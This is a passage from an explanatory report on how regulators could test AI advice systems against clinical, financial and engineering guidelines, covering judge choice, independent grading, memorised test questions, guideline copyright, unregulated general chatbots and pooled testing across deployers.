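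Setting a pass mark too early could also do harm. Scores can vary considerably with the choice of judge, so a pass mark of 0.80 would mean little unless the regulator also specified the test cases, the judge and how to correct for the judge's errors. Utah's pilots already use different agreement thresholds for different companies.

The lack of an independent grader may be easier to fix. FINRA leaves testing to its members, most assessments under the AI Act will be internal, and the FDA's exemption involves no grader. A developer that grades its own system can get a high score without lying, by settling each doubtful case in its own favour. A regulator could require an outside expert to regrade a random sample long before the profession agrees on a pass mark.

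### Test questions that models have seen

Researchers often publish their test questions so that others can check their work, and developers train models on text from the web. The training data may therefore include the questions and answers. A model could then answer correctly because it has memorized a particular invented patient, when the test is meant to measure whether it has learned the guideline.

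The effect can be large enough to determine whether a model passes. Suppose a model has seen 20% of the questions and gets all of those right, but gets only 60% of the others right. It will score 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 60, or 68%, which is 8 points higher than it would score on new patients.

There is direct evidence from mathematics, where researchers at Scale AI wrote new problems in 2024 to match a popular set of school arithmetic questions. Some models did noticeably worse on the new problems, while the strongest models did about as well on both sets. The gap therefore has to be measured for each model.

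A regulator could keep its test cases secret and replace them regularly. But then outsiders couldn't find mistakes in the answer key, and guidelines contain enough errors for that to matter. If the regulator published each set of cases after retiring it, clinicians could check the old key without developers seeing the new one.

### Who owns the guideline

A tester also needs permission to use the text. The NCCN, whose decision trees underlie MedGUIDE and CancerGUIDE, prints a notice on its guidelines that forbids readers to distribute them or use them with any AI model or tool. A judge model grades more reliably when it is shown the original wording, but a hospital would need the NCCN's permission before giving the model the relevant page.

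Copyright protects less than such terms do. In the United States, it covers the wording and arrangement of a guideline but not the medical facts or the idea of giving a particular drug. A tester can often restate a recommendation such as "offer this drug after surgery" in new words. Copying a whole decision tree is riskier, and a contract can prohibit uses that copyright allows.

Engineering codes are a special case because governments adopt many of them as law. In *Veeck v. Southern Building Code Congress* (2002), a US appeals court held that a man could post the building codes of two Texas towns online as law, because the towns had adopted them, even though a private organisation had written the model code. In 2023 another appeals court ruled that fair use allowed Public.Resource.Org, a non-profit group, to post technical standards that federal regulations incorporate by reference. That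 ruling concerned non-commercial posting.

Those decisions help anyone who wants to publish test cases based on an adopted code. They give less protection to a company that sells a checker, or to a tester who copies a model code that no government has adopted yet. The commentary that engineers use to interpret a clause may also remain under copyright. Regulators could avoid much of this by negotiating one licence for testing, so that each hospital or permit office doesn't have to negotiate its own.

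### Chatbots that no professional regulator tests

Many people ask a general chatbot instead of using a professional product. The FDA's and MHRA's authority over a product depends largely on its intended use. A chatbot that its developer offers for general use may fall outside both agencies' authority, even if millions of people ask it about medicines. FINRA supervises its member firms, so it has no routine power to test a chatbot from a company that isn't a broker.

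The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, has broader powers. It now has sole responsibility for supervising many systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The amended Act lets it order access to a system, inspect premises and appoint outside experts, so it could technically have doctors examine a chatbot's answers. But the Act gives it no clinical guideline or suitability rule to enforce. National authorities also keep responsibility for some areas, including financial institutions, according to EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*.

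Anna Reid could therefore get the same bad portfolio from two chatbots but have very different protection. If a UK advice firm's chatbot recommended it, the FCA could examine the file and she could seek compensation. If a general chatbot recommended it, there might be no file, no adviser and no authority that tests pension answers.

### When the guideline changes and the system doesn't

Regulators usually look for changes in the product. Under the amended AI Act, a high-risk system already on the market when the rules start is covered only if its design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A cancer system's answers may become wrong when doctors adopt a new guideline, even though its design has not changed.

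General duties offer some protection. Medical device makers must monitor their products after sale, and brokers must supervise their advice under the rules in force at the time. ESMA addresses the gap most clearly by asking firms to review their algorithms after legal changes. None of these duties sets a fixed deadline for a hospital to rerun the affected test cases when a panel withdraws a drug.

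A short, workable rule could require the deployer to name the guideline edition it tested against, retest the affected recommendations within a set number of days after a new edition, and suspend answers based on them if it missed the deadline. Recommendations withdrawn for safety reasons would need a much shorter deadline than changes in wording.

### Whether regulators should test outputs themselves

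The best argument for central testing is that many deployers use the same product, but each checks too few of its outputs to tell how often it fails. If one hospital checks 300 answers and finds no breach, the true breach rate could still be 1%. If 50 hospitals use the same version with the same settings and pool 15,000 clean answers, the highest plausible rate falls to 0.02%. A regulator can require them to share results, and can tell all 50 when one finds a fault. It can also afford expert graders and secret test cases that a small advice firm can't.

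Others would leave the duty with the professional or firm, for good reasons. An oncologist can see that a patient is too frail for the standard treatment, while a test contains only the facts its author included. A firm that must compensate clients for unsuitable advice has a reason to test the parts of its system most likely to cause losses, and a regulator may not know which parts those are. Official approval might even make people check less carefully. Much of what regulators want from a firm, such as managing conflicts of interest, can't be tested from a single answer.

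Liability works poorly, though, when nobody notices the harm. People who think they were well advised don't complain or sue. Most customers in ASIC's shadow-shopping study thought they had been well advised, but the regulator rated very little of the advice as good. A doctor who is liable for an AI-assisted decision can't find a fault that affects one patient in 1,000 by reading a few answers carefully, and usually has no access to the developer's tests.

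These arguments support limited mandatory testing more than they support a single pass mark for a whole profession. Regulators could start with rules that experts agree on and whose breach could cause serious harm, such as never prescribing a particular drug in pregnancy or never recommending a portfolio without asking about capacity for loss. Developers would report results for each version, and an independent grader would check a sample. The doctor, adviser or engineer would still be responsible for each decision, but would know how often the system breaks those rules.
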